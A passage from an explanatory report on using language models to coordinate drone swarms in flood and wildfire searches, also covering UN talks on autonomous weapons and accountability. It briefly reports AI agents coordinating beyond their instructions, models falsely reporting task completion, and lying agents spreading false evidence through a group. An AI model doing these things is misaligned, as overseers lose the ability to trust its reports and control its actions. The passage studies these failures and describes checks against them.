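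An expert group under the convention had been drafting those elements since 2024, with a mandate to "consider and formulate" them by consensus (United Nations, 2025). In August 2026, the ICRC praised the draft for reflecting areas of agreement among states in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, but by then the text was weaker. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, which relays a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia pressed for many of the changes. The final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, but kept a statement that human judgment and control are necessary to comply with the law of war.

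The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The talks ended early on Saturday, 21 November.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of how the mandate changed, though he supports a treaty. A majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference president confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according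 to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Under the new mandate, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028. It is due to advise in 2028 on the instrument's legal status and on whether to turn it into a binding protocol, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster. The outcome could therefore be a treaty, voluntary guidelines or another deadlock. Still, the mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only elements of an instrument.

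The United States had proposed five more years of work on a non-binding text. In its November paper, it argues that the law of war already applies and that governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty. It also argues that a treaty, which would bind only the countries that ratified it, would create separate legal regimes. In an earlier working paper, the United States (2019) called existing law a "comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons.

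Russia also opposed a binding agreement, but its reasons are harder to establish because much of the bargaining took place in private. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow hadn't authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind.

Treaty supporters wanted a deadline because they expect the technology to spread while governments talk. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and more than 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, but only a little over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text.

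The ICRC had wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year. It said it regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", according to A News. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

Supporters who give up on consensus could start negotiations through the General Assembly or outside the UN, as governments did with the landmine treaty. According to WGCU, the United States never ratified that treaty but reduced its stockpile over time and stopped deploying landmines. A treaty could therefore have some influence on major military powers that don't join, though it wouldn't bind them.

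### Who answers for a general goal?

Suppose the controller types, "Search all six sites, starting with the care home." The language model moves Drone 2 away from the pumping station for a second look at the care home roof, and a worker trapped at the pumping station dies before another drone arrives. The controller didn't mention the pumping station by name, and the model can't be held responsible for the choice.

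Under Part 107 of the US civil rules, the remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft. That clearly covers a collision or an unsafe descent, but it gives much less guidance on whether it was reasonable to search the care home twice before the pumping station. Answering that question could involve the controller, the rescue service that bought the system and the engineers who set its priorities.

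How much responsibility the controller should bear depends on the arrangement. With approval, the controller accepted the change and can reasonably be asked to explain why, provided the screen showed that the pumping station would have to wait. Under supervision, the controller had a chance to object, but whoever set the ten-second window shares responsibility if it was too short. In unattended operation, most of the responsibility moves to the people who chose the limits and decided to launch, because the controller had no chance to make the decision.

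For weapons, governments and campaigners agree that people remain accountable. Experts at UN talks drafted a principle in 2018 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", as AP's *Group* reported. Hinds says commanders remain responsible for the lawful use of force. Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

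They disagree about whether this works when a commander has given only a general goal. Human Rights Watch warns of an "erosion of accountability". If the commander couldn't know what the weapon would strike, a court may find it hard to show that the commander intended or should have foreseen an unlawful attack. The United States argues that existing law, together with testing and legal review before use, is enough. This argument is strongest for a weapon with a narrow task in a known place, because the commander can foresee most of what it might do. It weakens as the goal becomes broader and the system makes more of the choices.

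Armed forces are still working out what this means in practice. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army publication, offers five draft procedures for individual units because official doctrine doesn't yet include any.

Investigators also need records to determine who was at fault. The directive requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, but the expert group's final text dropped explainability and traceability. For the flood search, a useful log would include the original instruction, the priorities the model derived from it, the plan on the controller's screen and how much time the controller had to object. Investigators could then tell whether the controller overlooked a warning about the pumping station or the software never displayed one.

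## Do natural-language messages work over weak links and in large groups?

A controller can stop a bad change of plan only if it reaches the screen in time. The drones also depend on messages, which are hard to send during a flood because the water may have cut the power to mobile masts and hills block radio signals. Every extra drone adds traffic. Supporters of peer dialogue expect a group without a central planner to cope better with lost links, while supporters of central planning expect conversations to become too long and slow as the group grows.

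### How much the group has to read

Suppose each drone sends one 100-token message to all the others in every round. Dialogue among $n$ drones takes $n(n-1)$ deliveries per round, so the number of tokens the group reads is

$$100n(n-1).$$

A group of 4 drones has 1,200 tokens to read and a group of 20 has 38,000, which is about 32 times as much text for five times as many drones.

This counts each message only once, but the software usually repeats earlier messages in every new prompt. Over ten rounds, the group then reads $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ rounds' worth of messages, which is 66,000 tokens for 4 drones and about 2.1 million for 20.

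One broadcast can reach every drone in range, so each message needs to be sent only once. A hundred tokens of English take up roughly 400 bytes, so if 20 drones each send one message of that length, the total is 8,000 bytes. A link of 1 megabit per second carries this in 0.06 seconds, and a weak link of 10 kilobits per second takes 6.4 seconds. If the radios have to send a separate copy to each of the other 19 drones, the times rise to 1.2 seconds and about two minutes.

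Waiting for the models to reply can take longer than sending the messages. In a dialogue like RoCo's, the agents reply one after another. If each reply takes two seconds, a round lasts 8 seconds with 4 drones and 40 seconds with 20, long enough for a drone flying at 10 metres a second to cover 400 metres. A central planner can answer once for the whole group, although its prompt grows with every report.

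### The 2023 comparison

Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, compared dialogue and central planning with GPT-4 on four simulated tasks:

- In BoxNet1, fixed robot arms pass coloured boxes from cell to cell until each box reaches its goal.
- BoxNet2 is similar, but the arms have to pass boxes through corners that hold only one box each.
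- In Warehouse, mobile robots collect boxes along narrow paths without colliding.
- In BoxLift, robots combine their strength to lift boxes, and the models have to guess each box's weight from its size.

The BoxNet tasks had 4 to 32 robots, and the other two had 4 to 10. Besides plain dialogue and a plain central planner, the team tested two mixtures. In one, a central model wrote a draft and the robots' agents then discussed it. In the other, the agents could only object to their own part of the draft, and the central planner revised it. These are the success rates in percent, from 40 trials per task:

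| Task | Peer dialogue | Dialogue about a central draft | Central planner | Central planner with objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 25.0 | 52.5 | 75.0 | 82.5 |
| BoxNet2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 57.5 |
| Warehouse | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 62.5 |
| BoxLift | 52.5 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

Dialogue did worst on every task. The agents often repeated each other or kept proposing the same action. Agents did best when they could object to a central plan, partly because they noticed collisions that the planner had missed. But this used 2 to 22 times as many tokens as the planner alone, depending on the task. In BoxLift, full dialogue used 50 times as many as the planner alone.

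In most runs, the comparison avoided rereading by including past states and actions in the prompts but leaving out past conversation. When Chen and colleagues added the conversation to the best-performing design, success fell on all four tasks, for example from 57.5% to 32.5% on BoxNet2. Without any history, success on BoxLift fell from 100% to zero. A group therefore needs a record of what has happened, but rereading the discussion that led to it can make the group perform worse.

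These results are now mainly of historical interest. The GPT-4 version tested could take in only 8,192 tokens, and a dialogue that exceeded the limit counted as a failure. Current models accept much longer prompts. A more lasting problem is that every agent knew the whole environment, so the tests left out one of the main reasons for robots to have a dialogue, which is to share private observations.

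*Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) cites the comparison in favour of central planning, reporting that central communication succeeds more often with proper feedback. That is a fair reading, but the feedback came from the robots' own agents, so the more successful design did not rely on the central planner alone.

### Newer comparisons

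More recent test results are less one-sided. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. Central planning was more efficient because one model could consider both vehicles at once, but the gap narrowed as the tasks became harder. The test used only two vehicles, so it can't show what happens in a large group.

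*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that decentralised agents did better than a central planner on simulated household tasks involving up to four types of robot, including a drone. The robots describe their abilities, bid to lead and elect a leader, which proposes how to divide the work. Each robot then chooses its own actions, and the robots occasionally hold group discussions.

The central planner in this test was based on COHERENT but differed from the version that beat dialogue in 2024. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the central model chose every robot's action itself and received the complete history. Both changes probably made it weaker, given the earlier results for plain central planners and long histories.

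Coordination also adds work for software agents, which have no bodies or radios. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that decentralised coordination added 263% to the work of a single agent, central coordination 285% and a mixture of the two 515%. A coordinator may therefore save little work if every agent still has its own language model. The number of exchanges grew with the number of agents to the power 1.724, so doubling the group multiplied the exchanges by about 3.3.

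Central planning has a clearer advantage in formation flying. Li and colleagues report that central planners succeeded consistently, while some agents in an early decentralised system drifted towards the middle of the group instead of spreading out around it. LLM-Flock later held a formation with real drones by repeatedly adjusting each drone's plan to its neighbours' plans. The adjustments followed a fixed procedure, so the drones didn't have to negotiate their spacing in conversation.

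### Free text or a fixed record?

Drone 4 could report its observation at the care home in 143 bytes of free text: "Four warm patches on the flat roof of the care home. They are evenly spaced, so they may be vents. Someone with an ordinary camera should look."

A fixed record could use 1 byte for the drone's number, 4 for the time, 8 for its position, and 1 each for the site, type of observation, number of objects, confidence and battery level. The total is 18 bytes, about an eighth the size of the text.

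The record is also less ambiguous. It gives exact coordinates, while "the care home" could be ambiguous to a borrowed drone if the town has two. It includes the time, confidence and battery level, which the text leaves out. But it has no field for even spacing, so it omits the reason for suspecting vents. It would also be useless for reporting something its designer hadn't anticipated, such as a bedsheet with "insulin" written on it. A sensible compromise is to send the record every time and add a short note only when something important doesn't fit.

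In *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed-field records with dialogue using simulated robot arms. In their system, each arm's model chooses an action and reports it in fixed fields, along with any shared place or object it needs. A server applies simple rules and stops arms whose actions conflict. They compared this system with a central language model, a conventional scheduler and two forms of dialogue.

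| Method | Success rate | Bytes per trial | Delay per decision with eight arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed records | 64.0% | 43 | 0.013–0.018 s |
| RoCo dialogue | 58.0% | 3,147 | 8.1 s |
| AutoGen dialogue | 70.0% | 3,911 | 13.4 s |
| Central language model | 66.7% | 113 | 0.55 s |
| Conventional scheduler | 73.3% | 84 | 0.24 s |

Records reduced the traffic by a factor of more than 70 with a similar success rate. Some of the saving probably came from sending fewer reports, because the system had learned when an arm could safely skip a report. Without that rule, the arms sent five times as many reports. The conventional scheduler had the highest success rate. The exact delay is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 0.13 seconds for three arms.

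AutoGen's success rate rose from 44% with one round of conversation to 62% with four, but two further rounds added only one percentage point and used 48% more tokens.

Dialogue also did worse when the arms used models of unequal ability. AutoGen fell from 73% with similar models to 57% with very different ones, while fixed records stayed at about 67%. This weakens the argument that conversation makes it easy to add a borrowed drone. A weak model on board could lower the quality of the whole discussion, even if the drone can read the messages.

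All these models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might converse better. The tasks also favoured records, because Yang and colleagues knew in advance what kinds of conflict could occur. A flood is less predictable, so it would matter more there that records can't describe something unexpected.

### Can a model shorten the message?

Another approach is to keep natural language but have a model compress it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Talk Less, Fly Lighter*, tested this in a two-dimensional simulation. In the hardest scenario, eight drones had to reach an area in the corner of a map 2.5 kilometres across. One drone received the full instruction, and its model wrote a shorter version, which two relay drones passed on to others within 700 metres. Each drone that received it forwarded it and flew to the area, while the rest stayed behind.

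Lin and colleagues tested nine models in this and three easier scenarios. They measured the length of the compressed message as a share of the original and counted how many drones reached the area. Llama 4 Maverick compressed the most, to 24% of the original length, but only 64% of the drones arrived. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning both compressed to 35%, but 94% of the drones arrived with DeepSeek-V3 and only 59% with Claude. Success therefore depended on which details the model kept, as well as how much it cut.

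The team then varied the number of drones in the hardest scenario from 2 to 16, using GPT-4o. Success fell significantly as the group grew. The paper's explanation for this contradicts its own definition of compression, so the cause is unclear.

The paper also assumes a link of 1 megabit per second, which is hardly weak. Its bandwidth figures imply that a message was only about 79 bytes before compression, and the link would carry that in less than a thousandth of a second. Compression could therefore save almost no time, while a call to a language model might take seconds. Every model also received the current positions of all the drones at each step without using the simulated link, but a real group would have to transmit them.

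The experiments had no baseline that sent the original instruction, so they can't show whether compression helped or harmed the mission. They also didn't compare compression with a fixed-format record, which could have described the rectangular search area with four numbers. Compression makes more sense for long reports over very slow links, and the controller should be able to retrieve the original report.

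### Sharing a map when the link comes and goes

Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, tested communication under more realistic conditions. They used one drone and one ground vehicle, which didn't need a continuous link with each other. A person gave the ground vehicle a mission in ordinary words, and GPT-4o inferred what to look for, such as barrels and people after a chemical spill. The vehicle then sent this list to the drone.

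The drone followed a planned route and built a map as a graph. Points in the graph represented objects and stretches of road, and lines represented routes the vehicle could drive. After a set time, the drone flew towards the vehicle's last known position, transferred the map when the two came within range, and resumed exploring. It could also carry messages between robots that were out of contact with each other.

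After a kilometre of flight, the graph took up 12 to 17 kilobytes, compared with 530 to 699 kilobytes for the image maps in the group's earlier system. At 10 kilobits per second, a 17-kilobyte map takes about 14 seconds to send and a 600-kilobyte map takes 8 minutes. The vehicle's position report was 74 bytes.

In the chemical-spill test, the vehicle failed in all three attempts without a map. It succeeded in five of six attempts with the drone's map, and in all three with a complete map from satellite images. There were few attempts, but the vehicle succeeded far more often with the drone's map than without a map.

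The robots could exchange a map late, but the ground vehicle couldn't choose its next task without a connection to GPT-4o, which ran in a data centre. Cladera and colleagues had set up extra radio relays for calls to the model, but in a separate 1.2-kilometre mission the vehicle lost its connection and could no longer plan.

In the flood search, Drone 3 could store its findings while it was behind the hill and deliver them when it returned to radio range. This would work for a map of blocked roads, but a report of someone in the water is too urgent to delay.

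### On the drone, on the ground or in a data centre

A model running on the drone still works when the connection is lost, but it shares limited memory and power with everything else on board. In Cladera and colleagues' system, the drone's image-recognition models used 12 gigabytes of memory and took 3 to 5 seconds per image. The ground vehicle had a larger graphics processor and ran a vision-language model about once a second.

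Training for a specific job can compensate for a model's small size. Yu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on examples from their household tasks. When they removed the drone from a four-robot team without warning, the model completed 78% of packing tasks and all the sandwich and sorting tasks. GPT-4o, in the same system, completed 56% of packing tasks and 33% of each of the other two. Judging by the percentages, each task was probably attempted only about nine times. Yu and colleagues consider the 4-billion-parameter model small enough to be a promising candidate for running on a robot's own computer.

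Another option is to use a large model only before the mission. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) describes a system that turns a written command into the state of a tiny neural network on each robot. This network keeps track of the task, and another controls the robot's movements. The robots then coordinate without a language model. The paper demonstrates this in simulation and with real robots.

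When the model runs in a data centre, distance and long reasoning add delay, which reached 21 seconds per call in NAVER's tests. Running a large model on an on-site computer would at least avoid the internet connection.

Nguyen, Truong and Le (2026), in *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms*, examined this middle option in a simulated wildfire search. Software at a ground station finds the edge of the fire in a satellite image and divides the burning area into squares 450 metres wide. GPT-4.1 assigns the squares to 8 or 12 drones. Each drone runs TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to put its squares in order.

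With 8 drones, the missions took less than 25 minutes, compared with more than 30 for a simple algorithm that repeatedly chose the best-looking pairing of drone and square. With 12 drones, they took less than 17 minutes, compared with more than 22 for the simple algorithm. The central planner with objections from the 2023 comparison took about as long as the new system but covered less of the area. The study didn't test a proper optimisation algorithm, which might have done better than the simple one.

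The best group size depended on the models. With 12 drones on smaller fires, GPT-4.1 sometimes invented squares, omitted them or assigned them twice. With 8 drones on larger fires, each TinyLlama had too many squares to order and missed some. The software triggered a new plan if the total number of assigned squares was wrong, but a plan that omitted one square and assigned another twice would pass, because its total would be right. Comparing the lists of squares would catch this error.

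The design places the large model at a ground station, but Nguyen and colleagues called GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's online service, and they report no response times. Their study supports dividing the planning between a large model and small ones, but it doesn't show that a local computer could run the large model or answer faster than a data centre.

### Letting a model choose the arrangement

Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025), in *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation*, propose changing the group's structure during the mission. A language model selects the structure based on the task, group size, link quality and risk of drone failure. The options are central control, a hierarchy with lead drones, and a "holonic" structure in which drones form teams and communicate with their neighbours.

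In the simulation, the adaptive group grew to 126 drones, while the group under permanent central control never exceeded 20. But the assumptions largely determined this result. With $N$ drones, each drone used $5N$ units of energy per step to communicate under central control, $3\sqrt{N}$ in a hierarchy and 1 in the holonic structure. For 20 drones, these formulas give 100, about 13 and 1 units. Sadik and colleagues also assumed that a hierarchy needs at least 14 drones and a holonic group at least 42.

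Under these assumptions, a fixed rule would work just as well, with central control below 14 drones, a hierarchy from 14 to 41, and the holonic structure for 42 or more. The paper doesn't name the language model or measure how often it chooses correctly, and the team flew no drones. The idea is reasonable for a group whose links get worse during a mission, but the simulation doesn't show that choosing the structure requires a language model.

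### A flight test that could settle the dispute

*Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow instructions in ordinary language, also describes a trade-off between dividing work well with a central planner and being robust without one. Testing this claim requires both adding drones to the group and letting a communication link fail.

The organisers could repeat the flood search outdoors with 4, 8 and 16 drones, using dummies and heated panels in places the teams don't know in advance. They would compare peer dialogue, a central planner that accepts objections, and a conventional auction that uses fixed records. All three would use the same aircraft, sensors and collision-avoidance software. Both language-model designs would use the same model, running on the drones for dialogue and on a computer in the car park for central planning. Each drone would start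 with only its own observations, so it would have something to communicate.

Some flights would have a good link, some would be limited to 10 kilobits per second, and some would lose contact for two minutes. On other flights, the organisers would switch off the central planner or, in the dialogue and auction groups, a randomly chosen drone. They would record how many sites the drones searched correctly, how long each follow-up took and how much data the group sent. They would use an independent position log to confirm the visits.

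If one design succeeds in 90% of missions and another in 70%, the organisers need about 62 flights of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing three designs would therefore take 186 flights for one group size and one type of failure. A good first test would use eight drones and a two-minute loss of contact, because both the number of messages and the weak link should matter under those conditions.

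The comparison needs the auction. If dialogue beats the central planner when contact is lost but the auction does equally well, the advantage comes from decentralised control, not from natural language.

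## Do errors spread through the group?

Supporters of using language models in groups expect the agents to correct each other's mistakes, while critics expect them to pass the mistakes on. Nguyen and colleagues warn that one agent's invented fact can cause a cascade of misinformation, but their wildfire simulation didn't test this.

### One false sighting

Suppose Drone 1 photographs the farm in poor light, and its model mistakes a torn tarpaulin on the barn roof for two people. Its agent reports "Probably two people on the barn roof", with a confidence of 0.6. The agent that keeps the shared record shortens this to "Two people at the farm" and leaves out the confidence.

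The other agents plan around that entry. Drone 2 skips the pumping station to bring a second camera to the farm, and Drone 3 leaves the caravan park half searched to look for a route for the boat. Before either drone arrives, the controller asks whether anyone can confirm the sighting. Both agents have the record in their prompts, so both answer that there are two people at the farm. The screen shows three matching reports, although only one camera has pointed at the roof. The controller sends a boat to the farm, where the supposed people are a tarpaulin, and nobody has looked at the pumping station.

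Models make mistakes like the first one. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025), Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues showed a model a damaged blue and black bicycle and asked whether it was relevant to a search for a cyclist on a red one. The model answered yes once and no another time. *MM-UAVBench* (2025), a test of how models interpret drone images, found that models also confuse people's roles in a scene, such as which person the drone should track, and misjudge how the views of several drones overlap, which could lead a group to count one person twice.

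### Seven kinds of failure

The table follows a report through the flood search and gives a documented case of each kind of failure.

| Failure | In the flood search | Documented case | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong observation | A tarpaulin becomes two people | A model gave opposite answers about the same bicycle (Cleland-Huang and colleagues) | One artificial image |
| Ambiguous message | "Two at the barn" could mean people or drones | Agents treated a proposed action as one already done (Liu and colleagues) | Simulated robots |
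| Duplicated or dropped task | Two drones go to the farm and none to the pumping station | GPT-4.1 assigned some squares twice and omitted others (Nguyen and colleagues) | Simulated drones |
| Stale information | The plan relies on a ten-minute-old battery reading | A model that responded too late missed a moving target in all ten flights (NAVER) | One real drone |
| Impossible action | A route is too long for the battery | Agents agreed on plans that the software had to reject (Mandi and colleagues) | Simulated robot arms |
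| False report of completion | The record lists the farm as searched before any drone arrives | Models reported success without checking for arrival (Ramos Silva and Burke) | One aircraft at a time |
| Endless follow-up | Drones keep going back to the barn | Models repeated calls that achieved nothing (*Say the Mission*) | Ten simulated drones |

The cases come from different systems, so they don't show which failure is most common. One failure can also lead to another, as when the false sighting at the farm caused the group to drop the pumping station.

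### Tests with software agents

Most direct tests of how errors spread use software agents, which write code or answer questions and have no cameras or aircraft.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) exam ​ines seven popular multi-agent systems, because groups of agents often do little better than a single agent. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three categories: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Some agents repeat steps and some don't recognise when to stop, and either failure could keep a drone group following up endlessly. The final version covers more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work. These come from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the categories are probably more useful now than the figures for how often each failure occurred.

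Two cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) resemble the false sighting. In one, agents working in sequence settled on a confident probability because the later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticised each other's answers, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs often finish without an error signal, so such failures can be hard to detect afterwards.

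The most detailed measurements come from Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*. They planted one false statement, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the first agent in a group, and counted how many agents repeated or relied on the notice. In five of the six systems they tested, every agent eventually did, even in groups that included a reviewer.

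That result probably exaggerates the everyday risk, since agents are supposed to trust their instructions. When the team instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, the claim reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs, except with one system on one type of task, where it did so in 47%.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two systems with a central agent, a false statement that started with that agent reached the whole group. One that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10% of the agents in one system and 16% in the other. In systems where all the agents shared a conversation, the error reached nearly everyone within three steps. If drone groups behave the same way, a central planner would contain a single drone's false sighting better than peer dialogue would, but the planner's own mistakes would affect every drone.

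Xie and colleagues also found that later corrections came after more rounds of contaminated work, with an average of 1.0 rounds before a correction at step 2 and 3.9 before one at step 6. This increase is partly due to the measure, which counts the work done before the correction, not how hard the error was to remove.

Removing the source of an error may not stop the error from spreading. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), agents that each held part of the evidence could combine it to recover the facts if all of them were honest. When an agent with key evidence lied, honest agents could keep relaying the false evidence even after the liar had left. Observers with no evidence of their own made the group less sure of the false answer but didn't lead it to the correct one. By the same logic, the opinions of Drones 2 and 3 could at best make the controller more doubtful about the barn.

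Outsiders can also send a group false messages, so the drones need a way to verify who sent each report. And agents can cooperate when they are not supposed to. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of software agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated beyond their instructions in July.

### Twenty handoffs

Suppose a mission involves twenty handoffs, in which one agent passes a report or a task to another, and each handoff is correct 98% of the time. If errors are independent, the probability that all twenty are correct is

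$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

A check that catches and corrects half the errors reduces the error rate per handoff from 2% to 1%, and the probability of completing 20 handoffs without an error rises to $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. To raise that probability to 95%, the check would have to catch and correct about 87% of the errors.

These figures are unreliable if the agents share a model and miss the same errors, as with the approvals in peer dialogue. Suppose the check uses the same model and half of all errors are ones this model always misses. If the check still catches half of the rest, it catches only a quarter of all errors, and the probability of a mission without errors falls from 0.82 to $0.985^{20} \approx 0.74$.

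Errors also tend to cluster. In *MultiUAV-Plat*, which has 1,500 simulated tasks with hidden checks, the better of two systems passed 72% of the checks. Half of the tasks have at least four checks. If each check had an independent 72% chance of passing, and a task had to pass all its checks to succeed, at most about 49% of the tasks would succeed. The actual figure was 57.9%, probably because some tasks were much harder than others. Clustering leaves more missions free of errors than if errors were independent, but a mission with one error is likely to have several.

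A shared record can also turn one observation into several. CAIRN, the system Cleland-Huang and colleagues built for drone searches, keeps a probability for each of five search strategies. When a drone finds a clue, CAIRN updates the probability $P$ of the strategy that the clue supports to

$$P' = \frac{(1+\gamma)P}{(1+\gamma)P + (1-P)},$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.8 for a strong clue. In one example, searching the region around the missing person's last known position has a probability of 65%, and searching the waterways has 12%. If a drone finds the person's red hat in a lake, the probability for waterways rises to about 20%, well below the 59% that remains for the region.

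Suppose two other drones repeat the report and the software counts each message as a new hat. After three updates, the waterways reach 44% and the region falls to 41%, so one hat has changed the leading strategy. The paper doesn't report this happening, but the formula treats a repeated clue the same as a new one. The simplest remedy is to give each observation its own number and record which sensor made it. The screen would then show one sighting, however many times the agents at the farm repeated Drone 1's report. *When Truth Is Distributed* likewise recommends separating first-hand evidence from repetition and checking that sources are independent.

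### Rule checks

Rules work best when software can test them without interpreting a scene. *PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a complete plan for one simulated drone, and ordinary software checks each movement against a height range and a permitted area. If a requested height is out of range, the software changes it to the nearest permitted height. If a movement would take the drone outside the permitted area, the software cancels it and sends the model the reason, and the model can write a new plan a limited number of times.

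The team prepared 108 instructions, from "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3" to object searches and missions with several steps. Plans were most reliable when the instruction contained the exact numbers that a function needed. Three kinds of failure recurred:

- The model wrote a plan in the wrong format or broke a mission rule. The software caught these plans, and the mission either ended or the model tried again.
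- The detector didn't find the requested object or couldn't locate it reliably. The model avoided acting on uncertain detections, but after a long run of them its search plans became useless.
- The software rejected a movement because of the height or area limit. This kept the drone within its limits but could cause the mission to fail.

Uysal and colleagues note that in a mission with several steps, an undetected failure in one step can ruin the steps that depend on it. They give no failure rates and present their experiments as preliminary.

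In the flood search, rules like these would stop Drone 2 from flying into a mapped power line. They wouldn't stop it from flying safely to a tarpaulin, and a solver wouldn't either, because its proof covers the calculation but not the sighting that the calculation starts from. The position check described earlier can still catch a false report of completion.

### Checking whether a plan makes sense

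CAIRN adds "cognitive guardrails", which test whether a plan is sensible as well as physically safe. One compares the plan with the current search strategy. A drone needs a person's approval to switch away from a strategy that clearly leads, but if several are nearly equal, it may switch between them as long as it notifies the person. Another guardrail compares the likely value of an action with the resources it would use, so a drone may make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree but has to refer a resource-intensive search to a person. Hard limits on height, range and battery apply whatever the model recommends.

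Other language-model agents, called "advocates", look for legal, ethical and safety problems. They have different reference documents, which may help them notice different problems, but they aren't independent checks if they run the same model as the planner.

Cleland-Huang and colleagues demonstrated CAIRN with seven simulated drones looking for a lost girl. A drone inspected a red object and ruled it out. Later, after a red hat was found in the lake, the system proposed searching the waterways. A person approved the search, and a drone found the girl on the shore. The team set many of the probabilities by judgement and didn't compare the results with a version without guardrails. Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages took roughly 2.5 to 4 minutes, or about 10 to 15% of a 25-minute battery life.

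The same laboratory then tested a more independent check. In *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations*, Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2025) argue that a model reviewing its own plan can miss the same problems it missed when making it. Their system uses GPT-4o to interpret a clue and propose places to search, but a conventional probability model scores each place. It multiplies how easily the lost person could have walked there in the time available by how strongly lost people tend to be drawn to features such as trails and shorelines. The system accepts a proposed place if it ranks high enough and its score is close enough to the best one, sends borderline proposals to a human, and rejects the rest.

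The tests used ten search missions, half based on real incidents and half hypothetical. GPT-4o judged the relevance of 57 out of 60 clues correctly, and all three errors were relevant clues that it dismissed. The probability model treated the resulting search plans as follows:

| Location of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the expected search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
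| Far from the last known position | 26% | 30% | 44% |

These figures show how often the check intervened, not how often it was right, because the tests didn't establish where the missing person was.

The check also became less independent in a second test, where the probability model added the clue to its own map before judging the plan. This raised the probability of nearby places and therefore the number of accepted plans. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues suggest that this could let drones act alone more often. That is reasonable if the clue is real, but GPT-4o decides whether a clue is relevant enough to enter the map, so a clue it misjudges could lead to a search and also make that search more likely to be approved. Showing the controller the plan's score with and without the clue would reveal this dependence.

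### Second sensors, confidence and time limits

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Drone 4's thermal camera would probably show that the tarpaulin is no warmer than the roof, while a second ordinary camera at the same angle might lead to the same mistake. Neither camera helps if Drone 1 recorded the barn in the wrong place, because the second drone would inspect the wrong roof. *Multimodal Large Language Models-Enabled UAV Swarm* (2025) recommends adding precise sensors and observing from several angles and at several times, but notes that these measures increase cost and lengthen the mission.

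The same paper suggests asking models for confidence scores and running them several times to see whether the answers agree. Repeated runs would have exposed the contradictory answers about the bicycle. They can't expose an error the model makes every time, and a confidence threshold doesn't catch an error the model gives a high score. The scores may also look more precise than they are. CAIRN converts the model's verdicts of "high", "medium" and "low" into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, but this doesn't mean a "high" verdict is correct 80% of the time. To measure how often it is correct, the rescue service would need to compare many past verdicts with what was really there.

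Time limits on reports help stop the group from acting on outdated information. A person drifting in water that moves at 1 metre a second will be 300 metres away after five minutes, so their reported position should expire quickly. The position of a bridge can stay in the record for much longer. Time limits don't catch new reports that are false. They can also do harm if the software deletes an old sighting instead of requesting another look, because someone stranded on a roof may still be there an hour later.

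### Safe defaults

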